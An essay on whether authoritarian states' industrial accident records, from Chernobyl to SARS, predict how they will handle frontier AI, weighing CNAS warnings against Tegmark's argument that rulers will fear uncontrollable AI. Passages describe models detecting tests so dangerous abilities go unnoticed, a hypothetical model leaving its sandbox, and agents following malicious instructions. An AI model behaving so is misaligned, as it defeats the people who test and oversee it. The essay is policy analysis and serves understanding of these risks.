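# How far industrial accident records predict the way authoritarian states will handle frontier AI

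## What it would mean for an accident record to predict anything about AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. These models write software, answer scientific questions and, increasingly, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. An authoritarian state is one whose citizens cannot remove their rulers through free elections and whose government restricts the press, the courts and independent associations. China, the most prominent of these states today, already has companies that build advanced models. The accident record of authoritarian states is the known history of their industrial accidents and of how officials handled and reported them. Its best-known entry is the 1986 disaster at the Soviet nuclear plant at Chernobyl, in Ukraine.

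Some analysts treat this record as a forecast. In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2023), Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, began with Chernobyl and warned that Beijing's haste could invite an AI disaster. Others answer that a regime bent on control has its own reason to fear AI it cannot control, or that the race between countries and the nature of the technology matter more than the regime. The disagreement rests on a narrower question of how much anyone can infer about how a state will handle AI from how it has handled reactors, mines and chemical plants.

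### What running a frontier model involves

A trained model is a set of files containing its weights, the learned numbers that set how strongly each part of a neural network acts on the next. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the making and running of a model into six stages. Developers first collect and clean a very large amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they train the model on this data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model by rewarding good outputs and penalising bad ones, alternating this with rounds of testing. They then combine the model with other software, such as a chat window, web access, and filters that block harmful requests. Next, they deploy the system,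 either internally for their own use or externally for customers and the public. After deployment, they monitor and correct it.

Things can go wrong at any of these points. Developers may test a model in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment. But Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability can go undetected. Outsiders know especially little about internal deployment. *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021) sorts failures into three types. In a failure of robustness, unfamiliar input makes the system malfunction. In a failure of specification, the system pursues something subtly different from what its designers wanted. In a failure of assurance, the operators cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs. Loss of control is a severe failure of assurance in which the system acts outside what its operators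 authorised, in a way they cannot promptly stop or reverse.

An authoritarian state can come to run a frontier model in three ways, and they expose it to different parts of this list.

A state can build a frontier AI system itself, which takes it through all six stages. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars. A cheaper method, distillation, trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Because distillation needs a stronger model to exist already, it helps a developer catch up but cannot by itself advance the frontier.

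A state can use an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify. The original developer cannot recall such a model after release, and users can remove its safeguards more easily and run it without anyone else watching. The state then starts with a model that someone else has trained and tested.

Or it can steal the weights of a closed model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, identifies 38 distinct lines of attack and sets out five levels of security against them. A skilled thief can copy the weights without altering the original file, so the owner may never find out, as the trade publication SecurityWeek points out. That makes such a theft a hidden failure, one that leaves no sign its operators or outsiders would ordinarily notice. A follow-up RAND report describes the know-how behind a model as scattered across code,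 documents, conversations and people's heads. This makes it harder to contain than weights, but also means that a thief with only the weights may have little idea what the developers learned about the model's faults.

How a state obtains a model matters because the industrial record is largely about organisations and their safety culture, the habits by which an organisation notices, reports and acts on danger. Poor habits can spoil a training run if the state trains its own model. If it downloads or steals the weights, the relevant habits are those of the people who connect the model to other systems, decide what it may access and monitor what it does. Filters are often part of the surrounding software, so a thief who takes only the weights does not get them. The thief also has an obvious reason not to tell anyone if the model misbehaves.

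Most of the evidence concerns two countries, China and the Soviet Union. In Joe Webster's *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley likened China's position on AI to the Soviet position on nuclear power. But "authoritarian" also covers monarchies, military governments and personal dictatorships, some rich and some very poor, and there is no reason to expect them all to handle a dangerous technology the same way. *Government Repression and the Death Toll from Natural Disasters* found that deaths were highest at intermediate levels of repression and lower at both extremes. Floods and earthquakes differ from AI, but the result should discourage anyone from assuming that danger rises steadily with repression.

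### More accidents, worse response, less disclosure

People who say that an authoritarian state will "handle AI badly" may mean that it will have more accidents than a democracy would with the same models. They may instead mean that its officials will respond worse to an accident, by acting late or containing the wrong thing. Or they may mean that the state will disclose less to the public, to other governments and perhaps to its own engineers.

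All three appear in CNAS's *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), where Drexel and Caleb Withers write of the "outsized likelihood of AI catastrophes originating from China". They cite the Communist Party's efforts to speed up AI development, its record of mismanaging crises, and its censorship of information about accidents. Haste affects how often accidents happen, mismanagement affects what happens afterwards, and censorship affects who hears about them. An analyst could accept one of these grounds and reject the other two. A country might, for example, have frequent mine explosions, a good rescue service and falsified death tolls.

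Response shows why they need separate treatment. China has had a unified emergency framework, called "One Plan, Three Systems", since the early 2000s. Its emergency law splits the work into four phases. Officials first try to prevent emergencies and prepare for them, then watch for signs of trouble and issue warnings, then respond and rescue people, and finally rebuild. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) reports that the Chinese standards committee TC260 has adopted the same phases for AI emergencies, although much of the technical detail is still missing. Having a plan is weak evidence of a good response, but it is enough that we can't infer a bad response from a high number of past accidents alone. Under any regime, the government's response also depends on what private companies pass on, because they control most of the relevant data on what AI systems can do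 and how they fail, as Chatham House (2026) notes.

The three predictions are easy to confuse partly because common definitions mix them. *Catalyzing Crisis* counts an event as catastrophic when its effects are at first "unmanageable or mismanaged". By that definition, a state that responds badly to accidents will have more catastrophes than one that responds well, even if both have the same number of accidents. Secrecy distorts the count in the opposite direction. An accident record contains only the accidents that became known, so a secretive state will look safer than it was. Secrecy could therefore make the warning about authoritarian states too mild, but it also leaves investigators with less evidence about why the accidents happened.

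All three predictions are comparative, too. Someone can expect an AI disaster comparable to Chernobyl without expecting it to happen under an authoritarian government. CNAS (2025) has also used reactor accidents as a warning to the United States, citing the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania and the collapse in public support for nuclear power that followed.

### The links of the inference

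An argument from industrial accidents to AI is an argument by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the basic form of such arguments. A source resembles a target in certain known respects and has some further feature, so the target probably has that feature or a similar one. In one of its examples, the philosopher Thomas Reid argued in 1785 that it was "not unreasonable" to think the other planets might have inhabitants, because they orbit the sun as the Earth does, several have moons, and all turn on an axis.

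Reid's argument is weak, and a distinction from the philosopher Mary Hesse helps to show where. She separated the horizontal relations in an analogy, which are the likenesses between source and target, from the vertical relations, which are the connections, often causal, inside each of them. Reid had plenty of likenesses. What he lacked was much reason to think that moons or rotation were what made the Earth habitable. The encyclopedia adds that nobody has ever formulated an acceptable general rule for telling valid analogies from invalid ones, so each has to stand on its particulars. For the accident record, there are four:

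1. The record is real: authoritarian states did have more accidents, or responded to them worse, or disclosed less.
2. The record has causes that investigators can identify.
3. Those causes are also present where people build and run AI models. The carrying over of a cause or pattern from physical industry to AI is what "transfer" means here.
4. Nothing peculiar to AI outweighs them.

The dispute over AI is mostly about whether lessons from industrial accidents transfer to AI and what is peculiar to AI, so it makes sense to assume here that the accident record is real and its causes are as claimed, though neither is settled. In *Can we prevent disasters using socioeconomic and political policy tools?*, Tselios and Tompkins used data on 224 countries from 1960 to 2016 to estimate what makes a hazard turn into a disaster. Socioeconomic factors mattered more than political ones. For technological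 disasters, which include industrial accidents, population density had an especially strong effect, while the composition of the government and federalism had no detectable effect. These results make it harder to assume that politics is the main cause, but the study is not a clean test of regime type. Its statistical method relies on changes within each country over time, so it reveals little about countries that stayed authoritarian throughout.

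*Predictors of Societal Accident Proneness Across 92 Countries* (2016) found that road deaths, deaths at work and airline safety were strongly correlated across countries, which suggests that each country may have a general proneness to accidents. If so, a record in one field carries information about another, which gives some hope of extending it to a new field such as AI. Corruption (as against transparency) and education independently predicted this proneness. Neither is the same as authoritarian rule, and both vary a good deal among authoritarian states.

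What an accident record predicts about AI depends largely on what caused the accidents. If factories were dangerous because workers had little schooling and managers had little money, that cause will hardly apply to an AI laboratory with highly trained staff and a budget in the hundreds of millions. It may very well apply if the factories were dangerous because subordinates were afraid to report bad news. A count of accidents can't show which cause was responsible, and neither can the choice of reference class, the set of past cases used to forecast a new one. Soviet reactors, Chinese coal mines and national airlines would lead to different forecasts for the same laboratory.

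The last link concerns how AI differs from earlier technologies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. The differences that recur in them include that AI is software, advances quickly, is led largely by private companies and is hard to monitor. Hatz also reports that history is a limited guide because it often supplies only one case and never shows what would have happened otherwise. She does not dismiss the comparison, since learning that a nuclear remedy would fail for AI is itself a lesson. But predicting how particular states will handle AI requires a closer similarity between the technologies than drawing such lessons does.

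Many peculiarities of AI don't change how states compare with one another. Arnold and Toner argued that AI could cause more accidents than reactors or space shuttles because it will be used everywhere. That raises the expected number of accidents in every country, but doesn't necessarily widen the gap between them. A peculiarity would change the forecast only if it affected regimes differently. Accident rules may work well for hazards whose causes and remedies are established, and nobody may yet have such rules for frontier AI, in which case democracies would lose much of their usual advantage. Or rulers who insist on controlling what a model says may be just as suspicious of what it does.

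### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers below are made up, and serve only to show how the links combine. Take an authoritarian state and a democratic one that run comparable models. Before looking at any history, an observer gives a 50% chance that the authoritarian state's practice is the worse of the two. The accident record, taken alone and at face value, would raise this to 80%. The observer then puts the chance that the causes behind the record transfer to AI at 40%. If they do not transfer, the record is no guide and the answer falls back to 50%. The combined chance is

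0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.32 + 0.30 = 0.62, or 62%.

So a record that looked like strong evidence raises the observer's estimate by 12 percentage points instead of 30. Each additional 10 points in the chance that the record transfers to AI adds 3 points to the estimate, which is 53% if that chance is 10% and 77% if it is 90%. Two people who agree on every fact about Chernobyl can therefore differ by 24 points because they disagree about transfer.

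The 62% is the chance that practice is worse. It doesn't measure how much worse, or the chance of a catastrophe, which also depends on how many models a state runs, how capable they are and what they have access to. The observer would need to do a separate calculation for each of the three predictions. If they thought there was an 80% chance that secrecy would transfer, but only a 20% chance that the causes of the accidents would, and kept the other numbers the same, they would get a 74% chance of less disclosure and a 56% chance of more accidents.

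Under the assumptions so far, the forecast can fall no lower than 50%. It could fall further if authoritarian rulers have some reason of their own to be careful with AI. For example, if the old causes do not transfer, such a reason might reduce the chance of worse practice from 50% to 30%.

| Chance that the causes transfer | Result with no contrary cause | Result with a contrary cause |
|---|---|---|
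| 0% | 50% | 30% |
| 20% | 56% | 40% |
| 40% | 62% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 60% |
| 80% | 74% | 70% |
| 100% | 80% | 80% |

At the original 40% chance of transfer, the record and the contrary cause cancel out exactly, and below that the authoritarian state becomes the safer bet. The table also favors the record, because it applies the contrary cause only where the old ones fail to transfer. The same rulers might be careful with AI and still have frightened subordinates. If their caution also cut the 80% to 60%, the result at a 40% chance of transfer would be 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 42%.

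## The case that the record is a warning

Few people early in the Cold War would have guessed that its worst nuclear catastrophe would come from a little-known power station rather than a weapon. Drexel and Kelley open their *Foreign Affairs* article with this point because they think the debate about AI is repeating the oversight. Most of the attention goes to autonomous weapons and machine-speed warfare, and much less goes to engineers who might cause a disaster by accident.

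The accidents Drexel and Kelley have in mind don't require superhuman AI. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms reacting to one another temporarily wiped a trillion dollars off share values within minutes. In 2022, drug researchers used AI to generate 40,000 potential biochemical weapons in less than six hours. NotPetya, a cyberattack that Russia launched against Ukraine in 2017, infected computers across the globe. None of these began in China, but Drexel and Kelley argued that the danger of AI accidents is greater there than anywhere else. They gave four reasons: censors suppress the memory of past disasters, officials hide bad news from their superiors, the government pushes industries to develop in rapid bursts, and a country trying to overtake a rival accepts more risk.

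### Disaster amnesia

Drexel and Kelley write that a disaster in the United States fills the news, alarms the public and tends to produce tighter rules. After a train derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, in February 2023 and released a plume of toxic chemicals, state legislators were working on new safety regulations within months. The Chinese government keeps most such accidents out of the media and routinely falsifies death tolls. The result is what Drexel and Kelley call "disaster amnesia", in which people can't demand reform after accidents they never heard about and business owners who seldom answer for their mistakes have little reason to spend money on safety.

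Drexel and Kelley cite the 2011 collision of two high-speed trains near Wenzhou, a rare case that caused a public outcry. Officials found scapegoats, announced reforms and buried the wreckage. Drexel and Kelley say that such reforms had little effect on public safety, but they give no accident figures from before and after, so readers can't check this. Wenzhou is also an awkward example of amnesia, because the public found out and the government felt obliged to respond. They answer that Xi Jinping has since tightened control of the media, which makes exposure less likely today.

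If censorship suppresses the lessons of AI failures as it has those of industrial accidents, one Chinese developer could lose control of a model, settle the matter quietly with the authorities, and leave a second developer to make the same mistake a year later. The censorship would have to keep engineers ignorant as well as the public. Train passengers depend on the press to learn about a signalling fault, but AI engineers can also learn from colleagues, technical papers and failures that foreign companies disclose. Suppressing the lessons would therefore do the most damage when the failure happened at a Chinese company and only that company's employees understood it.

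Drexel and Kelley also blame amnesia for a general faith in new technology. They cite He Jiankui, the Chinese scientist who secretly edited the genes of human embryos and announced the birth of the babies in 2018. He expected praise and at first got it. After an international outcry, the government turned against him and he went to prison, but he has since resumed research. The AI equivalent would be a researcher who runs a reckless experiment because he expects a reward. The case supports that worry, but it also shows that the Chinese state will punish a scientist who embarrasses it, and other ambitious researchers presumably know that.

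### Officials who hide bad news

The second cause is that local officials hide trouble because they may lose their posts for reporting it. Their superiors believe that all is well, the problem grows, and admitting it becomes more dangerous for everyone who kept quiet. Drexel and Kelley trace China's famine of 1959 to 1961, which they estimate killed about 30 million people, partly to this process. Mao Zedong's Great Leap Forward, a campaign to collectivise farms and multiply steel production, created the conditions for a crisis, and officials turned a bad harvest into mass starvation by covering up early warnings.

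A smaller case shows more clearly how officials can benefit from hiding a disaster. In the 1990s at least one million people in China contracted HIV by selling blood or receiving contaminated transfusions. Reports came early and often, but local officials suppressed the evidence for years to protect their careers, and many of them were promoted even after the suppression came to light.

The best evidence for the warning case comes from two epidemics, because the second shows what the state had learned from the first. The government covered up the SARS outbreak of 2002 for about four months, and the disease infected more than 8,000 people worldwide and killed 774. China then invested $850 million in public health systems meant to prevent another cover-up. When COVID-19 appeared in Wuhan in December 2019, officials didn't acknowledge the risk of human-to-human transmission until 20 January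 2020, and by then seven million people had left the city.

On these figures, the delay fell from about four months to at most seven weeks. That may be a sign of learning, or COVID-19 may just have been harder to hide. The shorter delay still came before a far larger disaster. This is a discouraging precedent for AI, because software can copy itself or act on other computers much faster than a virus can travel by train, so a government could greatly improve its reporting and still learn of an accident too late.

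Suppose an engineer at a Chinese laboratory sees a model leave its sandbox during a test. Reporting the incident would delay a launch that her manager has promised to investors or a ministry, so he and the person above him both have a reason to call it a minor bug. In her interview with Joe Webster, Kelley added that whistleblowers in China have essentially no protection, face a large penalty and rarely succeed in raising public awareness.

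This cause looks the most likely of the four to transfer, because it depends only on a hierarchy where people are punished for reporting bad news, not on the physics of a reactor or the biology of a virus. It is unclear whether AI companies are such hierarchies. The people who hid HIV and SARS were mostly officials with party careers to protect, whereas an engineer at a private company can change employers. She may be more willing to tell her manager about a fault than her company is to tell the government.

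### Sprints and challengers

China has committed itself to becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Drexel and Kelley see this as another forced advance, like earlier ones that ended badly. They return to the Great Leap Forward, but a closer precedent is China's rush into the commercial satellite business in the 1990s, which combined complicated technology with commercial pressure. In 1996 a rocket crashed into a Chinese town, and outsiders still don't know how many people it killed. A similar rush in AI would mean developers shortening or skipping safety tests to meet a deadline that matters to the leadership.

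Chinese AI development is less clearly a sprint of this kind. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) confirms the 2030 goal and describes heavy state support, including an $8.2 billion fund for start-ups. But it attributes most of the growth to innovation at private technology firms, and finds that Beijing talks more about industrial applications than about a race to human-level AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* suggests that the race narrative itself may misrepresent what China is trying to do. A company that takes state money and sells software to factories is under some pressure to hurry, but less than a farming commune that has been ordered to melt down its tools.

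The fourth cause is China's position behind the United States. Theorists have long worried that competition would drive every participant to neglect safety. Drexel and Kelley think the pressure is unequal, because an established leader has more to lose and an ambitious challenger is readier to gamble. More specifically, Drexel and Withers argued in *Catalyzing Crisis* that states that believe they are slightly behind take the greatest risks.

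The *Foreign Affairs* article offers no case in which being behind, as distinct from being in a hurry, caused an accident. Being behind also has little to do with authoritarian rule. The United States was behind in space after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and it would be behind in AI if China took the lead. Anyone persuaded by the argument should worry about whichever country is behind, and about China only while it trails.

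### What the cases are cases of

Drexel and Kelley offer 13 Chinese and Soviet cases as evidence, along with a general reference to China's "grisly history of industrial accidents". The cases are of very different kinds.

| Kind of failure | Cases | Which prediction they mainly support |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents with complex technology | Chernobyl (1986), the rocket crash (1996), the Wenzhou train collision (2011) | More accidents, worse response, less disclosure |
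| Unsafe products and construction | Toxic toothpaste (2007), poisoned infant formula (2008), crumbling projects built abroad under the Belt and Road programme | More accidents |
| Deliberate acts with harmful results | Nuclear tests (1964–1996), He Jiankui's gene editing (2018) | Less disclosure |
| National policies | The Great Leap Forward, the one-child policy | Worse response |
| Epidemics and contaminated blood | HIV (1990s), SARS (2002), COVID-19 (2019) | Worse response, less disclosure |

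Only three of the 13 are accidents with complex technology, and one of those was Soviet. The list includes no mine explosions, chemical plant accidents or Chinese reactor accidents. The argument makes surprisingly little use of the industrial record, given that it is about technological accidents. Drexel and Kelley raise the possibility that COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory, which would move it to the top row, but nobody has established that it did.

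The two policy disasters are the weakest guides to AI. Forced abortions under the one-child policy happened because officials did what their leaders had told them to do, not because something malfunctioned. Such cases show that a government without opposition can persist in a terrible mistake, which might be relevant to a decision to hand courts or hospitals over to AI. But they are almost no help in predicting whether an engineer in Hangzhou will notice a faulty model.

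The epidemics are better evidence, but only about how officials respond to a crisis. SARS shows what Chinese officials did when early information was most useful. It doesn't show whether Chinese engineers are careless, because careless engineering didn't cause it. Taken together, the cases give fair support to the predictions that China would respond worse to an AI accident and disclose less about it, but much weaker support to the prediction that it would have more accidents.

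That matters because Drexel and Withers wrote of an "outsized likelihood", which most readers will take as a claim about frequency. The phrase is easier to defend under their own definition of a catastrophe, which includes mismanagement. But someone who wants to prevent accidents, not just contain them, learns little from a history of bad responses.

Drexel and Kelley also chose their 13 cases because they went badly. A rocket that hit a town in 1996 is poor evidence about the safety of Chinese rocketry unless we also know how many launches succeeded and how other countries' rockets performed. We likewise need to know about outbreaks that Chinese officials caught in time and disasters that democratic governments hid or mishandled. Drexel and Kelley mention American failures but never compare them with the Chinese ones on equal terms. They present the Ohio derailment as an example of learning,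 although legislators hadn't finished their work when the article was written.

A list of failures can still be useful. One well-documented case is enough to prove that a mechanism exists, and the promotion of the officials who hid HIV is such a case. Nobody should have to wait for a statistically adequate number of catastrophes before issuing a warning. But the claim that the danger is most severe in China compares countries, and bad outcomes from China alone can't settle that comparison.

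### What the optimism survey measures

The article's only figures comparing Chinese and American attitudes to AI come from a 2022 Ipsos survey. Drexel and Kelley report that nearly four in five Chinese respondents believed AI's benefits outweigh its risks, the highest share of any country, against 35% of Americans. They attribute the gap to disaster amnesia. In the interview with Joe Webster, Drexel said America was in its "Black Mirror" phase, after the television series about technology gone wrong, while China was still in its "Star Trek" phase.

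The survey measured public opinion, not how long a company tests a model, who can stop a launch, or what happens to an employee who objects. A country's laboratories can be more or less careful than its public's attitude suggests. Drexel and Kelley also cite surveys suggesting that engineers in American AI laboratories may be more safety-conscious than the public, but they cite no such survey of Chinese engineers. Instead, they quote Kai-Fu Lee, a prominent technology executive, on China's willingness to live with risks that would "scare away risk-sensitive American politicians". His remark concerns the government's tolerance for risk, which is at least more relevant than public opinion.

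The survey can't show that censorship caused the optimism either. Drexel and Kelley mention that it might also have come from China's escape from poverty during a period of very fast technological progress. People whose lives improved as technology advanced might be optimistic even if they had read about every accident. Kelley later conceded part of this to Webster. She said that optimism alone doesn't necessarily make China more dangerous, and that the real concern is the loose safety culture, reckless ambition, and long history of mishandled and forgotten crises that drive it. That is a sensible concession, but those claimed causes need evidence of their own.

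### Two objections the authors answer

Drexel and Kelley expected readers to object that China regulates AI more than the United States does. They replied that much of this legislation, like the rules for the Chinese internet, aims only to keep companies obedient and competitive and to suppress information that threatens the regime. In the interview with Joe Webster, Kelley asked whether China's support for international standards was "all for show". Drexel thought that China had writers on AI safety but that they seemed peripheral.

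The reply is strong against anyone who simply counts regulations, but weaker when a regulation serves two purposes, because a security review meant to catch forbidden political content might also catch a dangerous fault. The view that only a few marginal voices in China were concerned about extreme risks also dated quickly. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found "mounting evidence" in research papers, public statements and government documents that Chinese scientists and policymakers shared this concern. Drexel and Withers acknowledged some budding safety awareness that same year but did not change their conclusion.

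The other objection was that China trails the United States and so doesn't have the most dangerous models. Drexel and Kelley replied that people can bring out dangerous abilities by tinkering with existing systems, for instance by combining models to plan and carry out chemical experiments. They added that it is "all too easy to steal, copy, or clone" advanced models and then strip out their safety features.

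Later evidence supports this second answer. *Red Lines*, a CNAS report (Remler, 2026), states that by early 2026 at least seven Chinese developers were producing formidable systems, and one had released a model that scored just behind leading American models on popular coding benchmarks. The report also notes that anyone can remove even strong safeguards at minimal cost by fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further. Chinese safeguards are often weak to start with. According to the report, DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese open-weight model released in 2025, refused harmful requests about cyberattacks less than half as often as two American models did, and agents built on DeepSeek models were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions.

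These figures are in one way better evidence than any train crash, because they describe AI models directly. But they mostly concern misuse, and a developer that is lax about misuse could still be strict about preventing models from escaping their operators' control. People in any country can also strip the safeguards from an open-weight model. This shows that a lagging state can be dangerous, but not that an authoritarian state is more dangerous.

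Drexel and Kelley also conceded that the United States "confronts a high risk of costly failures" because it develops the newest capabilities, a point others often omit when they repeat the argument. The first serious accident could happen in America even if Chinese practice were worse, because American developers would encounter new dangers first.

### The claim since 2023

Drexel has repeated the claim several times. In CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), he compared diplomatic agreements, industry forums and domestic safety cultures as channels through which the two countries shape catastrophic risk. He judged that China's "deficient safety culture, despite the government's regulations", was probably the greatest source of danger among them. Here he accepts that the regulations exist and emphasizes how people behave under them. That position is easier to defend than the suggestion that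 the rules are mainly for show, but it is also harder to test from outside.

Drexel's policy advice changed more than his diagnosis. In 2023 he and Kelley recommended restricting easily weaponised research, setting global safety standards, monitoring advanced laboratories, and planning for failures that spread across borders. They also urged American companies and the government to strengthen their own safety work. By 2025 Drexel thought that simply outcompeting China in spreading AI around the world might achieve more than limited safety agreements, and he wanted America's international message to focus less on risks.

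That advice is hard to reconcile with the claim about challengers. If states that trail take the biggest gambles, a wider American lead gives China more reason to gamble. Drexel and Withers admitted in 2024 that Beijing's sense of being behind could make the overall risk worse. Drexel answers in *Promethean Rivalry* that near-equality would be hazardous too, because it would set off a race to the bottom. Both may be true, since a state that is hopelessly behind might stop gambling. But he would then need to explain how large a lead has to be before it makes China safer, and the argument from past disasters doesn't help answer that.

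*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes a related criticism, citing Drexel and Kelley among several texts in a passage on how people use the idea of an arms race with China to justify abandoning established safety thresholds. This is rather unfair to the 2023 article, which calls for more safety work at home. The criticism fits the 2025 report better.

CNAS has since put its emphasis elsewhere, and Remler's *Red Lines* does not present a Chinese Chernobyl as the main danger. Remler still traces the most significant risks to the Chinese political system, but he mainly means the party's deliberate uses of AI, such as surveillance, espionage and military use, and the spread of poorly protected models. He writes that uncontrolled autonomous behaviour "may not be unique to Chinese systems", and leaves most of that subject to other researchers. However, he doesn't withdraw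 the warning about accidents, and he is a different author writing about a broader subject.

Drexel, who has moved to the Hudson Institute, another Washington think tank, evidently still does. In August 2026 he told VOA's Korean-language service that the biggest reason China is vulnerable to AI accidents is that authoritarian states habitually fail to manage crises. He said subordinates don't report bad news, so nobody intervenes while the problem is small, and he gave HIV, SARS, COVID-19 and Chernobyl as examples. As further reasons, he said that the technology industry is proud of the government's appetite for risk and that censors erase past accidents from the record. He didn't mention the state-led sprint or the challenger's gamble in that answer. The reasons he gave are close to the part of the original argument that its own cases support best.

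Some analysts accept a version of that part of the argument but reject the rest. Kendra Schaefer, who heads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, holds that Beijing takes AI risk seriously and objects only to the premise that China's progress is the problem. Yet in the Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI Risk* (2026), she said that, judging by its conduct over COVID-19, she expected China to close itself off and not share what had happened if its open-weight models were involved in a major security incident.

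## The case that a state bent on control will be cautious

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thinks China's rulers want to keep power and will therefore hold back any AI that might take it from them. Tegmark is also president of the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce extreme risks from technology. If he is right, China's political system gives its leaders a reason to prevent the worst accident, even though it also gives the officials below them a reason to hide accidents.

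### Tegmark's argument

In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), an essay aimed mainly at Americans, Tegmark attacked the "entente" strategy of Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to develop powerful AI quickly, block its adversaries' access to chips, and use the resulting military and economic advantage to win over other countries. Tegmark replied that this would start a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform essentially all cognitive tasks at least as well as people. He calls this a suicide race rather than an arms race because, in his view, both sides would lose no matter which built AGI first, since researchers are closer to building it than to knowing how to control it.

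If nobody can control AGI, a government that lets its companies build it gives away its own power. Tegmark applied this argument to China in late 2024, telling CNBC that the Chinese government would have a reason not to build AGI "even if the U.S. didn't exist". He said "They like their power" at a technology conference that November, according to Web Summit's *US and China will intervene to halt 'suicide race' of AGI* (2024).

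Tegmark thinks caution doesn't depend on a treaty, because in a suicide race a government gains nothing by finishing first, whatever its rival does. He expects China and the United States each to impose safety standards on their own companies first, as they did for medicines and aircraft. They would cooperate only afterwards, when they started to worry about AGI in countries such as North Korea, and would then push the rest of the world into a moratorium until someone had solved the control problem.

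He doesn't expect China to give up AI in the meantime. He wants countries to go "full steam ahead" with tool AI, which he defines as controllable AI that helps people accomplish specific goals. Developers of anything more dangerous would have to offer a numerical safety guarantee, much as the builders of a nuclear reactor must show that the risk of a meltdown is below 0.0001% a year.

Other industries' records are less reassuring than Tegmark suggests. He is right that China, like almost every country, adopted safety standards for its own benefit. But poisoned infant formula, one of Drexel and Kelley's cases, still reached Chinese families in 2008. A government can write a rule out of self-interest without giving every factory manager a reason to follow it.

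Tegmark's evidence that fear of AGI has already influenced Chinese policy is also weak. He told CNBC that Elon Musk had described to him a meeting with senior Chinese officials in early 2023. Musk said he had warned them that a superintelligence, not the Communist Party, would end up controlling China. Some of them apparently hadn't considered this, and Tegmark said that China produced its first AI regulations less than a month later. CNBC contacted the Chinese foreign ministry and Tesla but published no confirmation from either.

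The dates of China's AI rules don't fit well with the idea that a warning about superintelligence frightened officials, and the rules themselves show little sign of such fear. According to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025), China already had rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022 and on deepfakes in January 2023. The draft rules on generative AI that followed in April 2023 required "truth, accuracy, objectivity, and diversity" in training data and outputs, and the final version in July was looser.

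### Four premises

For the argument to predict what China will do, four things have to be true of its leaders:

1. They believe that AI could escape human control, including their own.
2. They find out that a particular project is dangerous while they can still stop it.
3. They are able to stop it.
4. They fear losing control more than they fear falling behind.

Even if each premise had an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, all four would hold only about 41% of the time. The argument doesn't need every premise to hold fully, because a leader with only a vague fear of AI might still order extra tests. But a state can have an interest in avoiding disaster and still fail to adopt a policy that would avoid it.

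Tegmark conceded in 2024 that leaders in both countries hadn't yet fully understood what was at stake, and blamed industry disinformation. In the comments on his essay, he added that China's leaders seemed, if anything, more concerned about the risk than Western ones. A commenter replied that the evidence for this was fairly weak, a reasonable objection at the time.

The second premise depends on what senior leaders are told. A guest on a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology, an American group that campaigns on the effects of technology, called China's senior leaders "the ultimate backstop". The guest said they can stop anything they know about and directly oppose, but mostly have no opinion on the details of AI regulation or model design. They would therefore need someone lower down to recognise the danger and tell them, which is hard to take for granted given that officials concealed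 SARS and HIV.

The evidence that Beijing can stop a company is much better. Between 2020 and 2022 the authorities suspended the stock market flotation of the financial firm Ant Group at the last minute, fined Alibaba $2.8 billion, and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi immediately after it listed in the United States. They also shut down much of a private tutoring industry worth tens of billions of dollars. A government that can do this can surely close an AI laboratory, but it has less power once a company has released an open-weight model.

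Most critics reject the fourth premise. It depends on how likely a leader thinks it is that anyone can control AGI. If he thinks his own engineers probably can, he won't see the race as suicidal, and the prospect of a rival building it first becomes a reason to hurry.

None of the four premises is specific to authoritarian states. Tegmark says the United States has the same interest in not handing its power to a machine. Concluding that China would be more careful than a democracy requires a further reason. A ruler who means to stay in office for life may have more to lose than a president who will leave in a few years, and he may find it easier to shut a company down. Both suggestions are plausible, but Tegmark's essay doesn't establish either.

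### Why a coal mine is different

When a coal mine explodes, the miners die and the owner loses money. The rulers in the capital are in no physical danger, and they may have benefited for years from the cheap coal that careless mining produced. A chemical leak might embarrass the government or bring people onto the streets, but the government still commands the police. If Tegmark is right about AGI, the people with the power to impose safety rules would be among its first victims. Nothing in the record of mines and chemical plants shows how rulers behave when an industrial failure could replace them.

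The army may be a closer parallel. Rulers have always known that their own soldiers could depose them, but very few have given up their armies. Instead, they watch the officers and promote loyal ones. Rulers who thought of AI in the same way would probably build powerful models and work hard to supervise them. They would be more cautious than a mine owner, but much less restrained than Tegmark predicts.

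His argument also covers only the most extreme failures. An AI system that gives patients the wrong treatment or shuts down a power grid could kill many people without threatening to take power, which leaves the ruler in much the same position as a mine accident does. Drexel and Kelley were mostly worried about these ordinary accidents. They and Tegmark could both be right if China is lax about ordinary accidents but strict about anything that looks like a rival to the party.

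### Three things called control

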